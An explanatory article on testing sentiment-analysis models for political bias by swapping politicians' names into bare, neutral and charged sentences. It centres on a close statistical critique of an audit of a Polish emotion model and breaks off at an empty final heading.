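# Testing Sentiment Models for Political Bias with Politicians' Names, Neutral Sentences and Charged Sentences

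## Sentiment models and the idea of a bias test

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of how positive or negative a text is. It took shape around 2000 with programs that sorted customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and social scientists have since applied it to speeches, newspapers and social media. A sentiment model is any system that does this scoring. To test one for political bias, researchers give it texts that mention politicians and check whether the score depends on which politician a text names.

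These models mostly estimate valence, the position of a text on a line from negative to positive. Mohammad's *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), an overview of the field, traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who with two co-authors in 1957 had people rate words between opposites such as heavy and light or good and bad. The good–bad contrast was the most prominent part of what words connote. The name "valence" came from James Russell's 1980 work on emotion words. A word can have a valence without expressing a judgment. Mohammad's examples include "death", which has strongly negative associations, and "party", which has positive ones. A person's name can pick up associations in the same way.

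Valence has no standard unit. Some models score texts from −1 to +1, some from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and many only sort them into positive, neutral and negative. A gap of 0.03 in a study that uses a 0-to-1 scale is as large as a gap of 3 points in one that uses a 0-to-100 scale.

### Three kinds of sentiment model

The simplest kind of sentiment model is a word list. VADER, a list with rules tuned to social media text, stores a rating for each of its words. The blogger t-redactyl (2017) gives the rating for "good" as 1.9 in *Using VADER to handle sentiment analysis with social media text*. The program adjusts the ratings for negation and for words like "very", adds them up, and scales the sum *s* to between −1 and +1. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) gives the formula as *s* / √(*s*² + 15). For "The book was good", the sum is 1.9 and the result is 0.44,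 which matches the output in VADER's *Python Code Example*. Changing "good" to "kind of good" lowers the result to 0.38. A surname normally has no entry in such a list, so swapping one politician's surname for another's doesn't change the score unless one of them is also a rated word.

A trained classifier learns which patterns of words go with which labels from thousands of texts that annotators have labelled, rather than relying on fixed ratings. Hugging Face's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022) describes one such model, built for English tweets. Its developers first trained it on about 124 million tweets, so that it would learn general patterns of the language, and then on a smaller labelled set. For "Covid cases are increasing fast!" it returns the label "negative" with a score of 0.72. That score measures the model's confidence in the label, not how negative the sentence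 is. Other trained models predict a degree of valence directly. Both kinds of model can learn to rate a text lower because it contains a certain name, if annotators tended to give low ratings to texts with that name.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model with a written instruction. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT models "Is the sentiment of this text positive, neutral, or negative?" and told them to answer 1 for positive, 2 for neutral or 3 for negative. For news headlines, they asked for a rating from 1 to 7. This approach needs no labelled training texts, and one prompt works for many languages, which is why *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025) could cover 18 million tweets from 19 countries. But a language model has been trained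 on an enormous amount of writing about any well-known politician before it is given the test sentence.

Opinions on which kind of model is most accurate have shifted with the technology. *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a Polish sentiment model, still ranked trained models above prompted ones for detecting emotion. *Measuring Negative Campaigning* cites evidence that language models can beat both trained classifiers and human coders in many tasks, and language models have improved considerably since. The ranking matters less for bias because accuracy is an average over all texts, and a model that is nearly always right can still make its few mistakes in favour of the same political side.

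### Why an error tied to a name does more damage

Social scientists usually want to compare the valence of collections of texts that are too large to read, and rarely care about any single text. In *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, Iakovlev (2025) had a language model find where members of the British, Hungarian and Italian parliaments mention one another and score each speaker's attitude. Iakovlev then averaged the scores by party to track hostility over as much as four decades. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) ran an emotion classifier over newspaper coverage of the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. *Faces Speak Louder Than Words* (2024) scored Instagram posts about Biden, Trump and Harris before the 2024 American election. The result in each study is a difference between groups or a trend over time.

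Suppose a researcher compares texts about party A with texts about party B, and the model adds an amount *b* to every text that depends on whose politicians it names. Then

observed gap = true gap + (*b*A − *b*B) + random noise.

The noise shrinks as the pile of texts grows. Say the model's random errors have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, which is a lot. With 10,000 texts for each party, the noise in the gap between the averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. If the model also marks party A's politicians 3 points lower than party B's, that gap is still 3 points after 10,000 texts or after ten million, and the larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. (An error that is the same for everyone drops out, since only the difference between *b*A and *b*B enters.)

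Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, use a simulation to measure the contrast. It had 10,000 patients, some of whom had taken a new drug, and three annotators who recorded whether each patient's notes mentioned a bad reaction. The drug's true effect was 1.0. The first annotator flipped 15% of the labels at random, making it 85% accurate, and the estimated effect was 0.62. The second was about 94% accurate but missed a quarter of the real reactions among patients on the drug and only 1% among the others, which lowered the estimate to 0.37. The third was just as accurate as the second but mostly missed reactions among patients who had not taken the drug, which raised the estimate to 1.43.

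Random error also did some harm in the simulation. When labels are yes or no, random flips shrink a real difference towards zero, but they don't create a difference where none exists or reverse one. Errors linked to the group can do both. The simulation also describes a sentiment study if "took the drug" is replaced with "belongs to the governing party".

Yang and Wang reran a published study of Russian state television with language models in place of the human coders. Some models reproduced the original finding that Russian officials tend to be credited with good economic news. With other models, the result was roughly the reverse, and officials seemed more likely to be blamed for bad news. Yang and Wang do not trace this difference to the officials' names, so it is evidence that the choice of model can change a political conclusion, but it is not by itself evidence of name bias.

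Such studies usually report a validation figure as evidence that their estimates are reliable. Iakovlev, for instance, reports sentiment estimates accurate to roughly 10 percent of the scale. An overall figure is useful, but it doesn't show whether the errors fall evenly across parties, which takes a different kind of check.

### Whose sentiment the score describes

We need to know what a sentiment score measures before we can say that a name should not affect it. Mohammad distinguishes the sentiment of the writer, the reader, and the people mentioned in the text. In his example, "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis," the event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader who expresses no feelings. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether to label the sentence negative or neutral. Readers on opposite sides of a debate, or fans of rival sports teams, can also react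 to the same sentence in opposite ways.

Sentiment toward a named target is different again. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone and hostile to Trump. A model that rates overall tone should score it high; one that rates the attitude to Trump should score it low. The gap can also run the other way. "The minister lost her father last week" is a sad sentence that holds nothing against the minister, and Iakovlev's instructions to the language model separate a speaker's view of a politician from the politician's circumstances for just this reason. (Stance, strictly, is the position a writer takes on a target or a proposition, and a person can take one without any emotion at all.)

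These distinctions determine when a name should affect the score. A model meant to predict how conservative voters will react to a headline should respond to the name in it, because the voters will. Most social science research instead needs a model that measures what the text expresses, regardless of whether the reader likes the politician. Plisiecki and colleagues told their annotators to rate the emotion they read in each text, so a model trained on those ratings should not reproduce anyone's feelings about the person mentioned.

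### If only the name changes, the score should not

A bias test therefore scores the same sentence twice, changing only the name, so any difference between the scores can only come from the name. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, illustrate this with pop stars. Their sentiment model, which scored sentences from −1 to +1, gave "I hate Katy Perry" −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" −0.60, a difference of a quarter of the scale.

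A major advantage of the method is that nobody needs to know the right score. People could disagree about whether "I hate Katy Perry" deserves −0.5 or −0.9, but the test only checks whether two sentences that differ only in the name get the same score. A useless model can therefore pass. A program that gave every text a score of zero would show no name bias, so the test has to be used alongside a check of accuracy.

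The principle has exceptions. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the obvious one, which is that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same score, because the name in each sentence describes him, as an adjective would. For a test to be fair, whoever writes the sentences has to make sure they use the name only to identify a person.

### The test on first names

The best-known early version of the test looked for gender and race bias rather than political bias. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) used a competition in which 50 teams built programs to rate emotion in tweets. Along with the real test set, the teams unknowingly ran their programs on 8,640 short English sentences that the researchers had built from eleven templates. Seven templates contained an emotion word, as in "The conversation with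 my mom was heartbreaking", and four contained none, as in "I saw Amanda in the market". Each sentence referred to a person either by a phrase such as "my mom" or "my dad", or by one of forty first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men.

The "two hundred systems" of the title are 219 submissions to five tasks (anger, fear, joy, sadness and valence), so a team that entered several tasks counts several times. For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race. Because they ran 438 significance tests, they accepted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.05 divided by 438. Even so, between 75% and 86% of submissions, depending on the task, consistently scored one gender higher. On valence, 31 of 36 did, with 22 giving higher scores to women and 9 to men. The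 valence results for race were more lopsided, as 29 of the 36 submissions gave higher scores to European American names and only 4 to African American ones.

The differences were mostly small. Among submissions with a significant gender or race gap, the average gap was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the largest gap for a single pair of sentences was 0.34. Average gender gaps tended to be slightly larger in the sentences without emotion words, as would be expected if models rely more on the name when a sentence has few other cues. Far fewer of these gaps were significant, but this subset had only 44 comparisons per submission, so the drop is weak evidence of less bias. Most of the submissions with no significant gap had also rated real tweets poorly, an example of the useless-model problem.

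These figures are too old to describe today's models. The competitors used word lists, support vector machines and small neural networks, all from before the current generation of language models. The design has lasted, with its fixed sentences, a slot for the person and a statistical test on the differences.

### What a politician's name adds

"Amanda" in those sentences stands for a group rather than a particular person. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged over the names in each group, so the oddities of any one name were less likely to affect the results. A politician's name refers to one person, whose record, party and reputation may all appear in a model's training texts.

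A neutral sentence may stop being neutral when a politician's name is put into it. "I saw Amanda in the market" is small talk, but with a prime minister's name it reports a minor news event. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) gives "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" as a sentence that should get the same label whoever X is. That seems right for most politicians, but if X is a billionaire, the first half is false and a reader might suspect irony.

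A difference between two politicians' scores is also hard to attribute to party. If a model scores one party leader 5 points below another in the same sentence, the cause may be the party, but it may equally be the leader's gender, a scandal, a long spell in an unpopular office, or obscurity. Comparing two names cannot separate these explanations. Testing for party bias therefore requires several politicians from every party and some way of holding their other characteristics constant.

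## Three kinds of test text: names alone, neutral sentences and charged sentences

The Polish audit by Plisiecki and colleagues compares 24 politicians from five coalitions. Their model scored each politician's name alone, in eight neutral sentences, and in eight charged sentences on subjects such as taxes and foreign policy. A biased score is harder to tell from a reasonable one in some of these texts than in others.

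### The model

The researchers had built the model for an earlier project, described in *Predicting Emotion Intensity in Polish Political Texts* (Plisiecki, Flakus and colleagues, 2024). They collected about 1.25 million posts and comments from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, written by politicians, journalists, campaign groups and ordinary users, and selected 10,000 to be rated. Most posts were emotionally flat, so they favoured emotional vocabulary when choosing 8,000 of the texts and chose the other 2,000 without that preference. No text was longer than 280 characters, and five annotators rated each one.

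The researchers then fine-tuned Polish RoBERTa, a network that other developers had trained on general Polish text, to predict the average rating. They trained it on about 8,000 of the rated texts and used the rest for tuning and testing. According to its public page, *Polemo Intensity Model*, the model has 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model outputs a valence between 0 and 1, which the audit multiplies by 100.

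The model is accurate overall. Its valence scores on the test texts had a correlation of 0.87 with the annotators' average ratings. When the researchers retrained it ten times on different parts of the data, the correlation averaged 0.84. The model's scores for the test texts had a standard deviation of 22 points, which provides a scale for judging the audit's results.

Before training, the researchers replaced every username with a placeholder so that the model would not learn to recognise particular accounts. This removed politicians' Twitter handles but left their names in ordinary text, so the model could still learn from the names.

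### The politicians

To avoid choosing the politicians themselves, Plisiecki and colleagues took the names from three opinion polls on trust in politicians. Two were by the polling institute CBOS. CBOS's *Zaufanie do polityków w październiku* (2023) covers the days before the parliamentary election of 15 October 2023, and CBOS's *Powyborczy ranking zaufania do polityków* (2023) covers the first half of November. The five coalitions together won 96.25% of the vote:

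- Zjednoczona Prawica (United Right) was the right-wing governing coalition, led by Jarosław Kaczyński. It lost its majority in the election.
- Koalicja Obywatelska (Civic Coalition) was the main opposition force, in the political centre, led by Donald Tusk.
- Trzecia Droga (Third Way) was a centre-right opposition alliance under Szymon Hołownia and Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz.
- Nowa Lewica (New Left) was the left-wing opposition, with Włodzimierz Czarzasty and Robert Biedroń as its leaders.
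- Konfederacja (Confederation) was an opposition group on the right to far right, represented by Sławomir Mentzen and Krzysztof Bosak.

The groups are very uneven in size. The appendix to the audit's preprint lists only 20 of the 24 politicians, eight of them from the United Right. The missing four are probably Mariusz Kamiński, Jacek Sasin, Robert Telus and Zbigniew Rau, the only people in the two CBOS polls who are not in the appendix. All four were ministers in the United Right government, so that coalition would have 12 of the 24 names, compared with two for Konfederacja.

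Choosing names from polls keeps the researchers' preferences out of the selection, but the selection then depends on the pollsters' rules. CBOS always asks about the president, the prime minister, the speakers of both chambers and the heads of the main parties, so most of the United Right names belong to people in high office and most of the opposition names belong to party leaders. If people complain about whoever is in power, and the model learns this pattern, the result will look like bias against the United Right, and researchers can't tell the two apart using names from a single period of government.

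### What the model returned

| Test text | Example | Mean valence | Standard deviation among politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | Donald Tusk | 49.5 | 3.17 |
| Neutral sentence | [Name] likes to read books before bedtime. | 54.4 | 4.35 |
| Charged sentence | [Name] is a staunch supporter of free trade agreements. | 45.7 | 1.29 |

The means mostly reflect the wording. Several neutral sentences describe small pleasures, such as visiting a museum, and several charged ones contain verbs like "opposed" and "criticized". The last column matters more for a bias test because it shows how far the politicians' scores differ from one another. It would be zero if the name made no difference. The audit's regressions use one score per politician for each kind of text, which implies that the researchers averaged over the eight sentences.

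### Names alone

When the input is only a name, such as "Donald Tusk", the whole score comes from that name. Scores for the 24 names ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. Their standard deviation was 3.17 points, about a seventh of that for real posts, so the model does not score any politician's name as strongly positive or negative.

This test isolates the association the model has attached to a name, which need not be political. Some Polish surnames are also ordinary words. *Szydło*, the surname of former prime minister Beata Szydło, means "awl", and *bosak* means "boathook". Many of the names were also rare in the training data. Half of the politicians appeared in fewer than nine of the training texts, and two appeared in none. The model still returns scores for those two, and these must come from its earlier training on general Polish or from the spelling of the names.

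A name can carry party information. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, assembled transcripts of 16,130 US congressional hearings and trained a classifier to predict whether a question came from a Republican or a Democrat. The classifier was right 59% of the time with the speakers' names removed and 92% of the time with the names left in. Always guessing the larger party would have been right 52% of the time.

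Rudra and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's representation of a name reflects how people write about politicians of each party. But they trained the classifier on questions labelled by party, and with 1,774 committee members and millions of utterances, the same people almost certainly appear in both the training and the test data. The classifier could simply have memorised who belongs to which party. The result shows that a network of this type can use names as party labels when that helps it predict the labels in its training data. The Polish model had no party labels, but if its annotators rated texts about one party lower, the names would have helped it predict their ratings.

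It is hard to say what an unbiased model should return for a bare name. "Donald Tusk" expresses no sentiment, so no score is correct. One could ask for the same score for everyone, whatever that score is. But there is a reasonable argument against even this. The model's training penalised the squared difference between its score and the annotators' average rating. If all you know about a text is that it mentions a certain politician, the guess with the smallest expected penalty is the average rating of texts that mention that politician. Suppose texts about politician A average 40 because they are mostly about a scandal, while texts about B average 55. A model that returns 40 and 55 for the two bare names is then making a sensible prediction from very little information. (Plisiecki and colleagues use this average as a control in some of their regressions.)

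A model's guess about sentiment from a politician's name becomes an error if the model keeps it when the rest of the text doesn't support it. Testing names alone can't show whether this happens, and a name alone is also an unusual input for a model trained on posts and whole sentences. Different results for different names are therefore a reason to test further, but on their own they are weak evidence of harm.

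### Neutral sentences

The neutral sentences put the name into everyday situations. Besides the one about reading, the appendix lists "[Name] always takes the bus to work", "[Name]'s favorite color is blue", and one in which the politician decides that a meeting will start at ten.

Here we can defend an answer. A sentence about the starting time of a meeting expresses no feeling and should score near the middle of the scale. A sentence about enjoying books might deserve a little more. Whatever the exact number, it should be the same for Kaczyński as for Tusk. (The bus is a poor choice, since a prime minister who always takes it to work is either making a point or being mocked.)

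The politicians' scores differed more in the neutral sentences than for bare names, with a standard deviation of 4.35 points. This weakens the defence that the model is guessing sensibly, because it had several more words to go on, none of them hostile or admiring, and the name still changed the score. The audit does not explain the increase. Full sentences may look more like the posts in the training data, so what the model learned about names there may apply more strongly.

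### How Polish grammar interferes

In English, one name can replace another without any other change. Polish makes this difficult in two ways. Past-tense verbs show the sex of the subject, so "he went" is *poszedł* and "she went" is *poszła*. Names also change their endings according to their role in the sentence. Donald Tusk becomes *Donalda Tuska* in the Polish for "Donald Tusk's favourite colour" and for "presented by Donald Tusk" (*przez Donalda Tuska*).

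In the appendix, every past-tense verb that agrees with a politician's name is masculine. The shopping sentence, for instance, begins "[Name] poszedł do sklepu". But the sample includes two women, Beata Szydło and Elżbieta Witek, and a masculine verb after a woman's name is jarring in Polish. The appendix also uses the same slot where a name would need a different ending, and it doesn't explain how the researchers filled these slots.

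If the researchers inserted the names into the sentences mechanically, the women's sentences contain grammatical errors that the men's do not, and these errors could explain part of any difference between men and women. If they corrected the verbs, the sentences for men and women differ in the verb as well as the name. Comparisons among men are safer, although a missing case ending could still make a sentence look unnatural.

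Present-tense sentences with the name as the subject avoid both problems. "[Name] lubi czytać książki przed snem", the sentence about reading, works unchanged for any politician. Only three of the eight neutral sentences and one of the eight charged ones meet this standard. Anyone repeating the audit in Polish, or another language with similar grammar, could write all the sentences this way.

### Why the name matters less in charged sentences

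The charged sentences are closer to the texts that political scientists study. In them, a politician opposes a tax reform, promises more money for public education, criticises the government's foreign policy or expresses doubts about cybersecurity. The standard deviation among politicians fell to 1.29 points, less than a third of the figure for neutral sentences.

Plisiecki and colleagues attribute this to words like "support" and "against", which carry valence themselves and so reduce the name's influence on the result. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced pronouns with famous names in real online comments and measured how far a toxicity model's scores moved. The names changed the scores less when the original comment was more toxic, with a correlation of −0.48. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found slightly larger gender gaps in sentences without emotion words,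 which also fits this explanation.

The scale itself probably doesn't explain why the standard deviation falls from 4.35 to 1.29 for charged sentences. The model's last step uses an S-shaped function to squeeze its output into the range from 0 to 1, which flattens differences near both ends. At a score *s* (as a fraction of 1), a small change caused by the name before this step alters the score in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*). This is 0.248 at both average scores, 54.4 and 45.7 points, so the squeezing is the same at both. For squeezing to account for the drop, typical charged sentences would have to score around 8 or 92, which is hard to believe of remarks about free trade.

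Length is a more serious rival explanation, because a name may count for less in a longer text, political or not. The charged sentences average about eleven Polish words besides the name, and the neutral ones about six. Length can't be the full explanation, because bare names have no other words around them and still differed less than names in neutral sentences. But the audit changes length and political content together, so we can't determine from it how much each contributes.

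Averaging could also hide bias. If the model scores a politician's name slightly higher than others in a sentence about support and slightly lower in one about opposition, the two effects would cancel in the average. Scores for each sentence would show whether this happens, but the published results give only the averages.

### Does political context make the bias more systematic?

Plisiecki and colleagues found that the politicians' scores differed much less in charged sentences, but party and gender accounted for about as much of the variation as before. They suggest that political context may "prime" the model to focus on political information, which would make the bias more systematic.

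The evidence for this suggestion is thin. Party and gender account for 66% of the variation in charged sentences and 52% in neutral ones, which supports it. But they also account for 66.5% of the variation in bare names, which have no political context. If the context were responsible, the share should be higher for charged sentences than for bare names too. The regressions use only 22 politicians, and a standard approximation gives each of these shares a standard error of 8 to 10 percentage points, so the 14-point gap between charged and neutral sentences could easily be due to chance.

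A larger share can also go with a smaller bias. Multiplying each standard deviation by the square root of the share gives a rough size for the part linked to party and gender:

neutral: 4.35 × √0.52 ≈ 3.1 points

charged: 1.29 × √0.66 ≈ 1.0 point

The part linked to party and gender is about a third as large in charged sentences, though this is approximate because the regressions leave out two politicians and give more weight to those who appear in more training texts. The remaining variation shrank even more, from about 3.0 points to 0.75, so the share linked to party and gender rose. For a researcher comparing parties, the gap in points matters more than the share, and on these figures a charged text distorts the comparison less.

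A better test would change the political content and hold the rest constant. For example, it could compare "[Name] criticized the government's foreign policy" with "[Name] criticized the hotel's breakfast menu", which have the same verb and a similar length. The suggestion would be supported if party explained more of the variation in sentiment scores for the political sentences than for the others across many such pairs.

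### When the name changes what a charged sentence means

Prabhakaran and colleagues' example "he is like Hitler" uses a name as a description. None of the Polish sentences does this, but the office a politician holds can still change what a charged sentence describes.

In early October 2023, "[Name] criticized the government's foreign policy in the latest speech" would have described ordinary behaviour for Donald Tusk, the leader of the opposition. For Mateusz Morawiecki, the prime minister, it would have meant attacking his own government. The sentence about opposing a tax reform has the same problem if the reform is a government bill. A careful reader might see one version as routine and the other as a sign of crisis, and could score them differently without favouring either party.

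The right answer can also change with time. CBOS reports that by the November poll, the former opposition had a parliamentary majority and had chosen Tusk as its candidate for prime minister, while the president had asked Morawiecki to try to form a government. Tusk took office a few weeks later, which reversed the two men's roles in the example. The model learned from posts dating back to 2019, when the United Right was in government.

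So differences between politicians are easiest to justify in charged sentences, yet the model produced its smallest differences there. The politicians' offices may have had no effect on its output, or their effects may have cancelled out. A cleaner test would use sentences about things that any politician might do. "During the debate, [Name] promised to increase funding for public education" comes close, because governments and oppositions both make such promises.

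### Eight sentences are a small sample

The audit's results also depend on the sentences the researchers happened to write. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) measured how much the wording of such tests can matter. They took the seven templates with emotion words from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's gender test and wrote 40 variants with the same meaning, changing, for example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They had other specialists check the variants and ran all the templates through a sentiment model based on RoBERTa, the English relative of the Polish network.

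For each template, they tested whether the model scored men or women significantly higher. In 13 of the 40 variants, the conclusion differed from the original template's. Two templates kept the same conclusion in all six of their variants, while another's changed in four of seven.

The figure of 13 makes the method look worse than it is. In nine of these cases, a significant advantage for men became insignificant, and in three the opposite happened. A small change can be enough to push a result across the significance threshold. Only one variant reversed the direction of the bias. Across all 40 templates, men scored significantly higher in 28, women did in one, and there was no significant difference in 11. The tilt was fairly consistent overall, though testing a single template could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

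The Polish audit, with eight sentences of each kind, falls somewhere between these situations. Averaging over the sentences helps, but the audit's reported uncertainty comes only from differences among politicians, so its standard errors would be just as small if one unusual sentence caused most of a party gap. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that they used few sentences. A simple check would be to leave out one sentence at a time and see whether the party differences remain, then repeat the test with reworded sentences.

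Another remedy is to use real comments instead of writing test sentences. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. For the average comment, the highest and lowest sentiment scores across the names were 0.36 to 0.42 apart on a scale from −1 to +1, or 18 to 21 points on the Polish scale. Real comments are varied and resemble the texts that researchers will later score. They are also messier, because nobody can check thousands of them by hand to see whether each still makes sense with every name. The method would need some changes for Polish, where writers usually leave out the subject pronoun because the verb ending shows who is meant.

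## Regressing the scores on party and gender

Plisiecki and colleagues looked for party bias in the 24 scores with a linear regression. Averaging the scores by coalition would have been simpler, but the regression compares the coalitions while holding gender constant. It also measures how much of the variation among politicians coalition and gender together account for. They ran it separately on the bare names, the neutral sentences and the charged sentences.

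### The equation

A follow-up by the audit's first author, Plisiecki (2024), in *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding*, gives the equation in a short form. With a separate term for each coalition, it reads

valence = β₀ + β₁ · Third Way + β₂ · Konfederacja + β₃ · Civic Coalition + β₄ · New Left + β₅ · woman + ε

The five labels on the right are dummy variables, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. For Donald Tusk, "Civic Coalition" is 1 and the other four are 0, so his predicted score is β₀ + β₃. For Mateusz Morawiecki, all five are 0, so his predicted score is β₀. The United Right has no dummy because every politician in the sample who is outside the other four coalitions belongs to it. Men of the United Right are therefore the reference group, and each coefficient from β₁ to β₄ is the difference in predicted score between one coalition and the United Right for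 politicians of the same gender. The last term, ε, is the part of the score that coalition and gender don't explain.

Any other coalition could have been the reference group. If it were Civic Coalition, the coefficients for bare names would be −5.83 for the United Right and +0.32 for Konfederacja, but the predicted scores would be the same. Because the reference group is the United Right, the published significance tests compare each opposition coalition with it, not with the other opposition coalitions.

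### Weighting by mentions

An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, and every politician counts equally. The audit minimises a weighted sum,

Σ wᵢ (actual scoreᵢ − predicted scoreᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the number of training texts that mention politician *i*. Two politicians had no mentions and so a weight of zero, which is why the regressions have 22 cases and not 24.

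The weights are very uneven. Plisiecki and colleagues found 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, with 71 for the most mentioned, Jarosław Kaczyński. They don't report totals by coalition, but the standard errors reveal them approximately. If *W* is the number of mentions for a group, the squared standard error of the intercept is proportional to 1/*W* for United Right men, and that of Civic Coalition's coefficient is proportional to the sum of 1/*W* for the two groups. Solving for each group in turn gives these shares of the total weight:

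| Group | Share of the weight | Mentions, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| United Right, men | 62% | 285 |
| Civic Coalition | 22% | 100 |
| Third Way | 5% | 25 |
| New Left | 5% | 20 |
| Konfederacja | 3% | 15 |
| United Right, women | 2% | 10 |

Weighting names by frequency makes some sense, because the model had more opportunity to learn an association with a name that appeared dozens of times in training, and names that are common in political posts will also be common in the texts that researchers later score. But if the question is whether the model treats one party's politicians differently from another's, it is odd for Kaczyński to count many times more than a colleague mentioned eight times.

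Weighting also reduces the effective size of an already small sample. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the actual number only if all weights are equal. Half of the politicians appeared in fewer than nine texts and one appeared in 71, so the effective number can't be much above 15. The regression estimates six coefficients from this sample. An unweighted regression would show how much the results depend on a few famous names, but the audit reports only weighted ones.

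### The coefficients

| | Names alone | Neutral sentences | Charged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (United Right men) | 45.40 (0.67) | 48.61 (0.92) | 43.89 (0.26) |
| Third Way | 5.73 (2.37) | 9.09 (3.26) | 2.72 (0.93) |
| Konfederacja | 6.15 (3.10) | 8.37 (4.28) | 2.56 (1.22) |
| Civic Coalition | 5.83 (1.31) | 3.71 (1.80) | 2.30 (0.51) |
| New Left | 3.03 (2.56) | 5.46 (3.53) | 2.51 (1.01) |
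| Woman | 9.77 (3.48) | 10.10 (4.80) | 1.88 (1.37) |
| R² | 0.665 | 0.520 | 0.662 |
| Adjusted R² | 0.547 | 0.370 | 0.556 |
| Permutation p-value | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.018 |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. With this few cases, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors in each direction. For bare names, the interval for the gap between Civic Coalition and the United Right is 3.1 to 8.6 points. The estimate for Konfederacja is slightly larger, but its interval is wider, from −0.4 to 12.7, because the estimate is based on only two men and about 15 mentions.

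R² is the share of the (weighted) variation in scores that the predictions account for. It can only rise when a researcher adds a predictor, even a meaningless one, and the adjusted version corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here *n* is 22 politicians and *k* is five predictors. For neutral sentences, this gives 1 − 0.48 × 21/16 = 0.37, which matches the table. For bare names, an R² of 0.665 would give 0.560, not the published 0.547. A second table in the audit reports the same regression with an R² of 0.655, which does give 0.547 and also fits the published coefficient and standard error for gender. The 0.665 is therefore almost certainly a misprint, but the difference of one percentage point changes none of the conclusions.

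### A score for someone who isn't in the sample

For bare names, the model predicts 45.40 for a man from the United Right and 45.40 + 5.83 = 51.23 for a man from Civic Coalition. Adding the gender coefficient gives a prediction for a woman from Civic Coalition:

45.40 + 5.83 + 9.77 = 61.00

That is well above 56.6, the highest score any of the 24 names received. The sample has no such woman, because its only two women, Szydło and Witek, both belonged to the United Right.

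The prediction is so high because the equation simply adds a party effect and a gender effect. This assumes that the gap between women and men is the same in every coalition. The data can't test the assumption, because four of the five coalitions have an empty cell where their women should be. The coefficient labelled "woman" is really the difference between two United Right women and their male colleagues, and the equation extends it to everyone else. (Whether two women are enough to measure even that is a separate problem.)

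The table is not misleading if read only for the groups it covers. In this sample, the coalition coefficients are comparisons among men, and the figure for women applies to the United Right. The sentiment model is public, so anyone who wants a score for a woman from Civic Coalition can enter the name of Izabela Leszczyna or Barbara Nowacka, whose social media posts the researchers collected.

### Government against opposition

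All twelve coalition coefficients are positive. Whatever the text, the model scored the United Right's men lowest.

This pattern does not fit a left-wing bias, even though the United Right is a right-wing coalition. A left-wing bias should put New Left at the top and Konfederacja, which is at least as far to the right as the United Right, near the bottom. Instead, Konfederacja has the highest predicted score of any coalition for bare names and the second highest for both kinds of sentence. New Left has the lowest score of the four opposition groups for bare names. In charged sentences, the opposition coefficients all lie between 2.30 and 2.72, so the model scored a far-right party, a left-wing one and two in between almost identically, and all of them above the government.

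The first preprint of the audit, by Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models*, draws the natural conclusion that the pattern could reflect "an anti-government sentiment stronger than political leanings". Evidence from elsewhere makes this plausible. *Affective Polarization across European Parliaments* (2025), which scored speeches in six parliaments, found the opposition more negative than the governing side in every one, with the largest gaps in France and Poland. If Polish social media is anything like the Polish parliament, names of ministers will often appear in angry posts by their opponents. (That study measured the tone of the speaker. If the sentiment model had simply learned how politicians themselves talk, the opposition's names should have scored lower, not higher.)

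The twelve positive signs are weaker evidence than they look, because all the coefficients in a column share a reference group. If United Right men happen to score low, all four opposition coefficients become positive. Suppose that party had no effect and the five averages differed only by chance. If all five were equally noisy, the United Right would have the lowest average one time in five. If its average were perfectly precise, each opposition group would have an even chance of scoring above it, and all four would do so one time in sixteen. The true probability for a single column is between these two figures. The other two columns add little evidence, because they contain the same people.

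The contrast between government and opposition also depends heavily on Konfederacja. The other three opposition groups are all to the left of the United Right, so without Konfederacja, a bias against the right would explain their higher scores just as well. Yet Konfederacja has only two politicians, and its coefficient narrowly misses the 5% significance level for all three kinds of text. For bare names, the difference between Konfederacja and New Left is 3.1 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.9 by the same reasoning used for the weights. The data therefore fit the government–opposition reading only slightly better than a simple left–right one.

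More Polish names from 2023 could show whether Konfederacja really scores above the United Right, but not whether the United Right scores low because it was in government or because of a dislike of it in particular. The change of government in December 2023 makes it possible to test this by training a model in the same way on posts from 2024 and 2025. If being in government lowers scores, the new model should give lower scores to Tusk's coalition. If the cause is a dislike of the United Right, its scores should stay low in opposition.

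### How often chance does as well

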